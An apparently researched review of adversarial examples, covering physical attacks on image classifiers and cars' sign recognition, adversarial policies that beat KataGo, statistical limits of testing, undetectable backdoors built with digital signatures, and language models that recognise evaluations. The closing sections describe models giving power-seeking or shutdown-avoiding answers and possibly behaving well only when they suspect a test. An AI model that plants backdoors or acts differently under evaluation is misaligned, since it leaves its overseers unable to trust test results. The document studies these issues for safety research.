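In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether adversarial changes still cause errors when a camera captures the images. They printed altered ImageNet images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and ran the cropped photos through the ImageNet network Inception v3. They held the phone roughly straight in normal indoor light but did not otherwise control the angle or distance. The attacks used full access to the network and could change each pixel value by up to 16 brightness steps. Each row of the table comes from 102 randomly chosen images.

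| Attack | Accuracy on unaltered images, photographed | Accuracy on altered images, digital | Accuracy on altered images, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Many small steps | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely label | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

Kurakin and colleagues also measured a "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial images that the network labels correctly after they are printed and photographed. The rate was 12.5% for the fast method, the crudest attack, and 72.2% for the attack that targets the least likely label, which was the strongest on digital images. The researchers suggest that attacks with many steps depend on subtler patterns, which printing and photography tend to destroy.

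An attacker who can choose the picture may do much better. When the team kept only images that the fast method had turned into confident errors, the network labelled 5.1% of the photographs correctly. The same selection made the attack that aims for the least likely label less effective, raising accuracy on the photographs from 60.0% to 87.5%. Very confident digital errors seem to depend on an exact arrangement of pixels.

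*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a similar trial with a newer phone. This time, printing destroyed the changes made by the plain attacks, including the fast method. But when the attack used the network's predictions on photographs of the printed pictures, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. As with the broken defences, the failure of standard attacks was weak evidence that an adapted one would fail.

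### Stop signs and moving cameras

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a car's camera sees a sign from many distances and angles. They attacked the detector YOLO, which has to find objects in a scene as well as label them. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by a multi-step attack. At a metre and a half, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones.

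Lu and colleagues then fixed larger printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. In one drive it took a sign for a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. They argued that a car could simply take a majority vote over the frames.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. At a metre and a half, YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs too, so the attack had few detections to prevent. Distance also didn't always weaken the attacks. When the team used the fast method to alter signs against a separate sign classifier and then showed those signs to YOLO, it detected 70% as many of them as unaltered signs at half a metre, but only 23% as many at a metre and a half. The team had also optimised all of these attacks for one fixed image. Lu and colleagues accepted that the main question,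 whether anyone could make a change that works from most viewpoints, was still open.

Two other papers from 2017 showed that it was possible. Athalye and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, optimised an average over viewing conditions. For a chosen wrong label l, their attack looks for an altered object x′ that makes

E[ log P( l | t(x′) ) ]

as large as possible without changing the object's appearance too much. Here t is a random combination of conditions such as distance, rotation and lighting, and E is the average over them.

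A turtle was 3D-printed with a surface pattern designed to make Inception v3 label it a rifle. In 100 photographs taken from different sides, the network labelled it a rifle in 82, made other errors in 16, and was right in two. A baseball designed to be labelled an espresso got that label in 59 of 100 photographs and the correct one in ten. The network had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. Two objects are a small sample, but in simulation, 200 objects got the intended label from 83.4% of viewpoints on average.

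Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, put stickers on a real stop sign to fool a classifier for 17 American road signs with 91% test accuracy. The stickers were easy to see but looked like graffiti or abstract art. In photographs from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away, the classifier labeled the sign "Speed Limit 45" every time with the abstract stickers and ten times with the graffiti stickers. When the team filmed the sign with abstract stickers from a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour, the classifier made the same error in 84.8% of the sampled frames, so a majority vote across frames would not have corrected it.

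The attack succeeded in all 15 photographs, but even if the positions had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of about 82%. The researchers also had full access to the classifier, and they cropped each photograph to the sign first, so the classifier did not have to locate it.

The cropping mattered because detectors have to find the sign themselves. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues next showed, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), that the stickers did not fool leading detectors. Two months later, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented physical signs that fooled YOLO and another standard detector, Faster R-CNN, though this took large changes to the signs.

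### Sign recognition in production cars

These trials used research models, but *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving, even though the attackers had no access to its software. This result shows that a commercial product can fail, but it doesn't establish how many do.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) made the first large comparison in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four cars from best-selling brands, all 2023 or 2024 models, and drove them at up to 5 miles an hour past signs altered with stickers in an empty rooftop car park. The stickers were meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from the cars. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

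The team reproduced three published attacks, including the one from Eykholt and colleagues. Because the cars' software is secret, they optimised each attack against two research detectors and relied on it transferring to the cars. Two of the cars read stop signs and three read speed limits, so with two detectors there were ten set-ups per attack. They tried each set-up three times.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Set-ups that worked on production cars |
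|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' stickers | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| A second attack, from 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| A third attack, from 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attacks worked in 2 of 30 set-ups (6.67%), compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the best published record never worked, although its designers had fooled one commercial car with it. Laboratory transfer rates were a poor predictor of success against deployed systems, much as test scores had been a poor predictor of accuracy on new photographs.

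But the two set-ups that worked did so in all three runs. Both hid the stop sign from the same car, which had recognised the unaltered sign every time. Three runs are too few to estimate the success rate of any single set-up well, since one that fails three times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 63%. The low overall rate is better established, because the other 28 set-ups failed in all 84 of their runs.

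Wang and colleagues think one reason may be that some cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars had retained the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each, it hides the sign only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

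Memory makes it harder to hide a real sign from a car but easier to make the car detect one that isn't there, because a single false detection is enough. An attack with an independent 10% chance at each of ten moments succeeds 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results for hiding attacks with memory included, some success rates fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the model.

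However, memory doesn't explain the results on the cars very well, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks tried on that car, and both successful attacks were against a car with memory. Differences between the research detectors and the cars' own software may matter more. The team estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this estimate counts every car sold by five brands, and the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

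### Evasions by real attackers

Everything described so far in this section is a demonstration by researchers. People also get past deployed filters for gain or mischief, but the known cases look quite different from these demonstrations.

For *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, Tuovinen and Halunen searched six public databases in November 2023 for incidents in which someone deliberately exploited a weakness in an AI component and caused real harm. They found six that met all their criteria. Another 27 partly met them, and most of these were demonstrations by people who meant no harm. Of the six, two involved chatbots and one was a malicious software package, which is hard to count as a weakness in a model. The other three appear in the table with two demonstrations for comparison.

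| System | Who attacked it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's filter for false claims about COVID-19 | Users | Made small deliberate changes to posts |
| TikTok's video moderation | Users acting together | Uploaded many versions of a suicide video |
| Face recognition in a Chinese local tax system | Fraudsters | Hijacked the camera input and obtained $77 million with false invoices |
| Email filter of the security company Proofpoint | Researchers | Trained a substitute model and attacked that |
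| Sign recognition in production cars | Researchers | Put optimised stickers on signs |

The Proofpoint case comes from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that includes both incidents and demonstrations. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reviews the catalogue's cases and accepts one as a real evasion, but describes it as closer to brute force.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that attackers rely on simple tactics and guesswork. In a 2023 talk about the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues said that they had searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. Whether such incidents have occurred depends on how adversarial examples are defined. The altered Facebook posts were deliberately constructed to make a classifier err, but nobody has shown that their writers used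 an optimiser.

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts then had to check. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the pages used tricks known for decades.

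This is the best field evidence available on the question, but it has two gaps. The sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would have excluded any page that fooled the detector completely. Optimised changes often produce confident errors, so the sample is poorly suited to finding them. The attackers' methods are also inferred. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reuses 100 of the pages, points out that only the pages' creators could confirm what they were trying to do.

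Later studies of phishing also found simple ways to evade detection. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) tested six detection systems on more than 450,000 real phishing sites and analysed 6,000 failures by hand. Some systems recognise a fake page by the logo it copies, and leaving out the logo defeated them. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues spent ten months collecting messages that had passed every layer of protection at five companies. The collection includes only messages that recipients reported, so it misses those that fooled the recipients too.

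Copyright filters face similar opponents. To evade them, people who illegally stream films and sports crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the poorer picture.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that attackers don't use gradients, applying it to systems that detect network intrusions, but it relies on the 2022 paper for support and adds no new observations. Apruzzese and colleagues were more careful in their talk than in their title. On a slide near the end, they asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

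### What practitioners report

Surveys of companies have found that few have noticed such attacks. *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a 2022 survey, asked practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Three respondents, or 2.1%, described an evasion attack, and two described tampering with training data. Some doubted that what they had seen was intentional.

Most companies were not looking very hard for attacks on their models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews with 28 organisations, found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect or respond to such attacks. An organisation that can't detect attacks may truthfully report that it has seen none, even if it has been attacked. Apruzzese and colleagues cite later interviews in which the general view of countermeasures was "Why do so?" and many developers said they had never thought about securing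 their models.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in 2022 that the main expense in a cybercrime is the engineering, not optimising an adversarial example, because criminals need a tool that generates many varied attacks with no shared feature that would make them detectable. He asked why his company should prioritise adversarial examples when its detection already misses so many attacks of more common kinds.

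A 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors shows how much an expert's time matters. Researchers usually measure the effort behind an attack by the number of test inputs the attacker sends. The winning team needed 320 but was the last to finish, while the third-place team used 608 and finished first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal might well prefer the third-place team's method because it was quicker.

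Deployed systems are also harder to probe than research models. Facebook's spam defence has several layers, each a mix of machine learning and other techniques. The first layers block anyone who sends test messages in bulk, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The system also delays its response, so a spammer may not learn which message failed or why. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, point out that academic studies often test a model alone, although in practice it is one part of a larger system.

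### The realism critique

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had already argued that most defences addressed a threat nobody faced. In the usual set-up, the attacker receives a random input and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues found more than fifty defence papers that used these rules, and asked what real attackers need to preserve in an input.

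| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact appearance of a given input | No compelling example found |
| The content of a given input | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| An unsuspicious appearance | A banned person passing face-recognition cameras and guards |
| A payload | Spam that still advertises, malware that still runs |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone |

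Only the case in the first row requires an invisible change. In the others, a subtle change may help the attacker but usually isn't necessary. The attacker can often also choose the starting input, as spammers do when they build their images from scratch.

Attackers have easier methods than adversarial inputs, even in the standard examples. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which works at every angle and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway. A forger gains little from a cheque that fools only the machine, because a bank clerk later looks at it.

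Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits an unmodified input and hopes the classifier gets it wrong. Any classifier with a test error above zero is vulnerable to it. Many defences raise the test error, which makes this attack easier.

They supported the argument with an experiment on the adversarially trained digit network from Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken under the usual L∞ rules that allow only small changes to each pixel. They drew a line at a random position across a digit, which left the digit easy to read. Half the time, they needed six tries or fewer to find a line that made the network fail.

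Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this in a separate subsection. He argued that errors matter to security if they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, even if they take up no volume in the space of inputs. Designers should therefore estimate how often an attacker will be present before trading accuracy for robustness.

### Small changes as a test

One reply to the critique doesn't depend on what attackers do. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* offered small changes as a toy problem that would be easy to score. If a change is small enough, the altered picture keeps its original label, so a computer can count errors without human judgment. For almost any other image, a person would have to decide what it shows.

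Small changes are also useful for testing worst-case claims because they heavily restrict the attacker. A classifier that fails under small changes also fails under any broader rules that allow them. One such failure refutes the claim that a classifier always recognises a stop sign, whether or not a criminal would cause it.

Passing such a test proves much less, as the experiment with drawn lines showed. Gilmer and colleagues report that, contrary to the original hope, the best solutions to the toy problem do not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack.

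The critique and the reply are mostly compatible. Gilmer and colleagues are right that a defence against invisible changes has little value as a security product. They also allow for research with other aims, and Goodfellow adds in a footnote that work on small changes can be useful basic research. In slides that urge researchers to attack real systems, Carlini (2021) wrote "I don't care if a defense is robust" and said he wanted papers to offer something new.

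### How much the scarcity of incidents proves

Few public reports of attacks exist, and they typically omit crucial facts about the company involved and its system. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, combined earlier reports with new ones and still had only 32 AI security incidents of all kinds. *Position* (2024), which proposes a way to report such incidents, says they do not seem to be widespread so far. Tuovinen and Halunen also read the six cases they found as a sign that the problem is small, but they expect their search missed some.

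An invented example shows how few reports to expect. Suppose that attackers try optimised changes 1,000 times in a year and succeed at the 6.67% rate from the car trials. If victims notice one success in ten and publish one in ten of those, the expected number of reports is

1,000 × 0.0667 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.7

The chance of a year with no reports would then be about 50%. With 100,000 attempts, the expected number of reports would be 67. The lack of reports is therefore evidence against very widespread use, but it is consistent with either occasional use or none.

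A successful evasion also rarely shows how the attacker found it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), another demonstration by researchers, acknowledges that a real attacker might try random changes and keep the best ones instead of computing gradients. The resulting file could exploit the same weakness. Evidence that attackers don't use gradients therefore doesn't rule out that they exploit the errors gradient-based methods find.

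The scarcity of incidents is better evidence that attackers have easier methods than that classifiers are robust. If leaving out a logo gets a phishing page past a detector, the attacker has no need to find out whether an optimised image would also fool it. Attackers could turn to such images if defenders block the easier methods.

The field evidence gives companies a good reason to address ordinary evasion before invisible changes, but it is weak evidence that a classifier would withstand such changes. One of the four production cars missed a stop sign on every run of two attacks, and nobody could have predicted which car from an incident database.

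## Whether alignment can be certified by testing

People who worry about advanced AI often take adversarial examples as a warning that testing cannot show that a system is aligned. Some steps in this inference are much more secure than others.

### From misread images to misaligned systems

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An aligned system pursues what its developers and users intend in every situation it meets, including situations nobody tested.
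2. An ordinary test samples some situations. A good score shows that failures are rare in situations like those.
3. A system can have an excellent score and still fail in situations very close to ones it handles well.
4. People who search deliberately for failures often miss them.
5. So a system may pass both ordinary tests and deliberate searches without being aligned.

The experiments establish the middle steps of the argument for image classifiers. They are direct evidence about methods of evaluation, but they bear on alignment only by analogy. When AlexNet labelled photographs "ostrich", it was wrong about what the pictures showed and was not pursuing any goal. A misaligned system might understand its situation perfectly and still pursue the wrong goal.

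People also draw conclusions of very different strength from the argument:

- Average-case tests do not bound the worst case.
- Adversarial tests, which search for failures, have not reliably bounded it either.
- No testing could ever certify alignment.

Average-case tests don't bound the worst case. The toy classifier with its slivers of error shows this mathematically, and the 2013 networks showed that it matters in practice. A sceptic could still hope that the problem would disappear in systems good enough at their task.

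### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of that hope. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The best programs play far better than any person. They learn by playing against themselves, so their training already includes an opponent that tries to win.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but could not see the network's parameters. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

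Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary had more points. The team then added a rule that prevents such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They trained another adversary against the patched program, and this one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

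| KataGo's search per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 steps | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 steps | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million steps | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million steps | Original | 50 | 72% |

The team estimates that with 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary loses to amateurs. KataGo's predicted chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

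These results answer several objections to the image experiments. The adversary makes only legal moves, so the attack doesn't depend on invisible changes that no real opponent could make. The weakness also appears in other superhuman programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A team member who is an expert player learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

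Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Those years of ordinary play were in effect a huge average-case test, and they didn't reveal a flaw that a person can learn to exploit. This makes it hard to keep hoping that enough skill will make a system reliable in the worst case, at least for systems trained in the usual ways.

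### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the newest version, even when that version used only 32 search steps per move. After more training against the new version, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against it at 4,096 steps per move, using a slightly different form of the same attack. Anyone who had tested only with the original attack would have thought the problem was solved.

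In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied three defences. The first was KataGo's own programme of training on attack positions, which by then had run for longer. For the second, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the weakness came from the network's structure. They then trained new adversaries against each defence.

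| Defence | Attack | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same defender | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
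| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from capturing one back.

The nine rounds of training are the most informative case, because the final defender had beaten all eight attackers it trained against. A separately trained attacker still beat it in 81% of games, though training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. The new ring attacks looked much like the old ones to people and were no harder for them to stop. The defender's training helped somewhat, since the same attacker won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 steps.

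Together with the broken defences for image classifiers, these results strongly support the claim that adversarial tests have not reliably bounded the worst case. The claim is only about past tests, though, and it has exceptions. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues kept nearly all of its claimed robustness under later attacks. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might produce a fully robust Go program, so the obstacle may be the computing power needed to find varied attacks rather than anything more fundamental.

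### Zero failures in n trials

A developer might give up on excluding every failure and ask only that failures be extremely rare. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)^n

Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

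| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

If each trial is a task that takes an AI agent an hour, three million trials take about 340 years of running time, though a developer can run many copies at once. Raising the confidence level to 99.9% requires 6.9 million trials.

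People can easily read too much into a small number of tests without failures. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which a tool failed at random at rates set by the researchers. At the three lowest rates, between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, no failures occurred in 90 batches of 50 trials. Even at a rate of one in 1,000, a batch of 50 has a 95% chance of containing no failures.

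How much a clean record proves also depends on what counts as a trial. Testers of dangerous capabilities often divide a long task into steps and start the agent at the beginning of each. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what testers can conclude if the agent fails every time. If it fails ten times at each of four steps, its chance of success could still be about 9% at every step, at 97.5% confidence. If any failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at a step. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance of finishing stays below 1% for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than in the test, and the test can't show whether that is true.

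Long tests of capable systems usually find failures, and developers fix the ones they see. They then need to know how many kinds of failure they haven't seen. The statistician I. J. Good (1953) estimated the chance that the next trial produces a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 12 kinds of failure each occurred once in 10,000 sessions, that chance is about 0.12%.

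A developer who keeps checking this figure and stops testing once it looks low enough may be relying on a chance dip. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive an upper bound that remains valid no matter when the developer stops testing. On records of real coding-agent sessions, this bound was tighter than simpler ones based on Good's estimate. The basic method requires independent test sessions drawn from the distribution of real use, and someone who can recognise a failure and decide whether it is a new kind. An extension allows the test tasks to come from a different distribution, if the tester knows how it differs.

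All these calculations treat a failure as a yes-or-no event and use no other information about the system. A developer with other good evidence that failures are rare could reasonably be more confident than the table suggests, but the extra confidence would come from that evidence.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

A small test can reveal more if it measures how close each trial came to failing. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query may produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. Their method estimates this probability for every query in a small test, then uses the ten highest values to estimate how high it would be for the riskiest query in a much larger set.

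The extrapolation relies on a regularity in extreme values. If p is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, then

−ln(−ln p)

should rise in a straight line with ln n. This means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. In an invented example, p is 0.0001 at 100 queries and 0.001 at 1,000. The value of −ln p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of ¾. Two more steps take it to 5.2 and 3.9, which predicts a p of about 0.006 at 10,000 queries and 0.02 at 100,000.

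Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The average error over all test sizes was about a factor of 50. The method underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

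They also studied misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 different standing instructions for a model, such as telling it to act as a medical or sales assistant, and gave it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the small test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

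This is good evidence that some rare behaviour can be predicted from tests in which it never occurs. But the tests and the simulated deployments drew on the same kinds of query, and the deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, while companies handle billions of queries a day. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to how it acts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that a change in the inputs, whether accidental or caused by an attacker, can make catastrophic failures much more common.

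### Undetectable backdoors

Extrapolating from test results doesn't help if a failure depends on an input that no tester can produce. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest developer can build a classifier with such a failure. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, without the bank noticing.

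It can use a digital signature, a standard tool of cryptography. A signer has a secret key for producing signatures and publishes a second key, with which anyone can check them. The company proceeds as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Add a component that treats most of each application as a message and the unimportant digits as its signature, and checks the signature with the public key.
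3. If the signature is valid, let this component decide the output. Otherwise leave the ordinary classifier's answer unchanged.
4. To get an application approved, sign it with the secret key and put the signature in the unimportant digits.

The company can now slightly change any application to get whatever answer it wants. But nobody without the secret key can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, so accuracy tests and adversarial attacks give the same results for both. If one random input in 2^128 carried a valid signature, testers would need about 10^39 trials under the 3/n rule.

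The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography depends on it. The proof also assumes a tester who can only submit inputs and see outputs. Someone who could read the program might notice the signature check, although they still couldn't pass it.

Goldwasser and colleagues have a second construction that hides the backdoor even from someone who can inspect every parameter and all the training data. The developer follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with its random numbers. The proof that the backdoor stays hidden assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard, and it covers only networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the construction had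 not been tested on any real architecture, and that a later method for arbitrary networks relies on cryptography that is still impractical.

The theorems concern developers who plant a backdoor on purpose. They don't show that ordinary training produces one, and there is some reason to doubt it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples installs the trigger, the model has learned to recognise the trigger from them. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training procedure and learn it too. An attacker therefore can't feasibly use this method to install a trigger that is infeasible to learn. Experiments on four language models agreed with the theory.

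By similar reasoning, a model that learns from examples is unlikely to acquire a cryptographic trigger by accident. This is only partly reassuring, because a defender in Kaneko's setting already has examples of the trigger, while someone testing an apparently well-behaved model would not. Even a simple trigger, such as a future date, can be absent from every test.

The claim that testing can't certify good behaviour is therefore close to proved for testers who can only query a system built by a dishonest developer. It is false as a claim about all testing, because exhaustive testing works when there are few enough inputs, and randomized smoothing uses sampling to give a worst-case guarantee, though a narrow one. Goldwasser and colleagues recommend a form of smoothing to disable backdoors, which works if the user knows roughly how large a change the backdoor needs. They also suggest making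 the developer prove that the training was honest, including the choice of random numbers, which means checking how the system was made instead of testing it.

### Models that recognise a test

Statistical guarantees require tests that represent real use. An image classifier cannot tell a test photograph from any other, but a capable language model may infer from the details of a task that it is being evaluated. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and several system cards published with new models in 2026 discuss it.

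Its effect on the 3/n rule is easy to calculate. Suppose a model recognises a share q of its tests and behaves well in all of those, and that it fails at rate p in the other tests and in real use. Each trial then reveals a failure with probability (1 − q)p, so a clean record shows only that

p ≤ 3 / ( (1 − q)n )

Trials that a model recognises as tests may not show how it behaves in ordinary use. If it recognises 99% of them, only 30,000 of three million clean trials count as evidence, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. That bound allows up to 100,000 failures in a billion uses. If the model recognises every test, the trials set no bound, and running more of the same kind won't change that.

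Awareness can also bias results in the other direction. After a security incident in July 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, researchers ran several models in simulated environments to study the behaviour involved. Their report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), distinguishes two kinds of awareness. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may act more recklessly than it would in reality, so the test overstates the danger. A model that realises its alignment is being tested may hold back, so the test understates the danger. In a majority of their runs, most of the models considered whether services such as the code-hosting site GitHub were simulated. This figure alone doesn't show how far the results were biased, because a model can consider the possibility without acting on it.

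More realistic tests should help. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers took tasks from their own staff's everyday use of a coding agent and ran them inside the test environment. This separates signs of testing in the task from signs in the environment. They also asked models whether a given record came from a test, which measures whether a model can tell but not whether it behaves differently as a result. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a larger OpenAI study of about 1.3 million real conversations, which examined how well simulated deployment predicts a new model's rate of misbehaviour. The study also aimed to find out whether simulated deployment makes models less suspicious than hand-written tests do.

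*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states the most general form of the worry as a theorem. If a system adapts to being evaluated, passing a finite set of behavioural tests can't uniquely identify it as aligned, because a misaligned system could have passed them too. This is correct, but its force depends mostly on the assumption that the system adapts to evaluation. Without that assumption, the argument resembles the general problem of induction, which applies just as well to bridges. Engineers still trust tests of bridges, partly because they understand the physics and partly because a bridge doesn't behave differently when it is being inspected. The theorem is a good reason to find out whether a model adapts to tests, but it isn't evidence that any particular model does.

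### Differences between adversarial examples and alignment failures

Some differences make testing for alignment look easier than testing for adversarial robustness. The pixel patterns that fool classifiers almost never arise by chance, and a failure that requires an optimiser may not matter if a system has only ordinary users. Alignment failures may also be more consistent across situations, which would make them easier to find by random sampling than adversarial images are. A power-seeking system would presumably seek power in many kinds of situation, and if it did so in 1% of situations, 300 random trials would have a 95% chance of revealing the behaviour at least once.

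Rare failures may also be tolerable. A system that gave 1,000 rude answers in a billion uses would have an excellent record. For failures like these, the definition of alignment at the start of the argument is too strict for practical purposes, and ordinary testing can support a weaker one. But if a single failure could do irreversible harm on a large scale, a bound of 1,000 failures in a billion uses gives little assurance.

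Other differences make alignment harder to test. An alignment failure may not need an attacker, because a new kind of task or more power to act could be enough to trigger it. Testers can rely on a picture keeping its correct label when its pixels change slightly, but they have no comparable rule for whether an agent's plan is what its users would want. Even recognising a failure may therefore require careful judgement. Coherence makes a wrong goal easier to detect, but it could also help hide one, since a capable system with such a goal would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test.

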